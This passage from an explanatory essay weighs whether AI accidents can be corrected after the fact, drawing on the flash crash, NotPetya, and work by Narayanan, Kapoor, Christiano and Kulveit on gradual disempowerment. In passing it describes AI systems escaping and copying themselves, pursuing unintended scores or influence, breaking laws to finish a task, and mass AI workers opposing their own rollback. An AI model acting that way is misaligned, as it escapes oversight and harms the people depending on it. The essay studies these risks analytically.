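The main reason for optimism about accidents is that people can study what happened and fix the cause before the next accident, and a malfunctioning program won't try to get around the fix. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that the flash crash led to new limits on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. They recommend similar protections for AI, including making systems default to a safe state when something fails and giving AIs access only to what their tasks require.

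They also argue that an AI has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

This objection is strong when accidents are visible, survivable and easy to trace. Even then, the first fix may not be enough. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short next time. In August 2015, the newer circuit breakers halted trading in hundreds of shares and funds within a day, and this made some funds harder to price.

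Repairs can also come too late. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw in March 2017, and in May another piece of malware, WannaCry, used the same flaw to infect computers around the world. Many companies still had unprotected machines when NotPetya appeared six weeks later. NotPetya could use passwords from those machines to reach protected ones. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in preparing for such shocks, partly because preparation requires many organizations to work together.

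Learning from accidents also fails if the first one is too large to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for a company so powerful that it "might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. Their other exceptions are races between competitors who neglect safety, and an agent that escapes and copies itself. They think regulation can usually deal with races, and they favor decentralization partly because it limits how much any one failure can destroy.

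Gradual disempowerment is harder to repair because there may be no accident to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. People who benefit from a harmful system may also defend it, even if the system cannot defend itself. Kulveit and colleagues note that tobacco companies resisted the regulation of cigarettes for decades. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that once people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they could no longer reverse the decision, because nearly everyone doing anything in the world, mostly the AIs, would oppose reversing it.

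### Are these harms caused by misaligned AI?

NotPetya was conventional software, not an AI, and its makers intended it to destroy data, so it is a case of misuse. The flash crash is closer to misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish accidents from misalignment, in which a system works as commanded but the command doesn't match what people wanted. The selling algorithm followed its instructions, which didn't require it to take price into account.

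The distracted AI at the nuclear plant is a borderline case of misalignment. If it let the reactor overheat because it preferred poetry, it was misaligned. If it lost track of the task, the failure did not come from its objectives, so it would not be misaligned under Carlsmith's narrower definition. People near the plant would be in the same danger either way, but better objectives might fix the first problem, while the second needs better memory or an automatic shutdown.

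Christiano's scenarios involve misaligned AIs, which pursue scores or influence that people did not mean them to pursue, but gradual disempowerment need not involve any. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Every AI involved could be doing what its owner asked, such as cutting a company's costs, while the companies and governments using these AIs became less and less responsive to people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.
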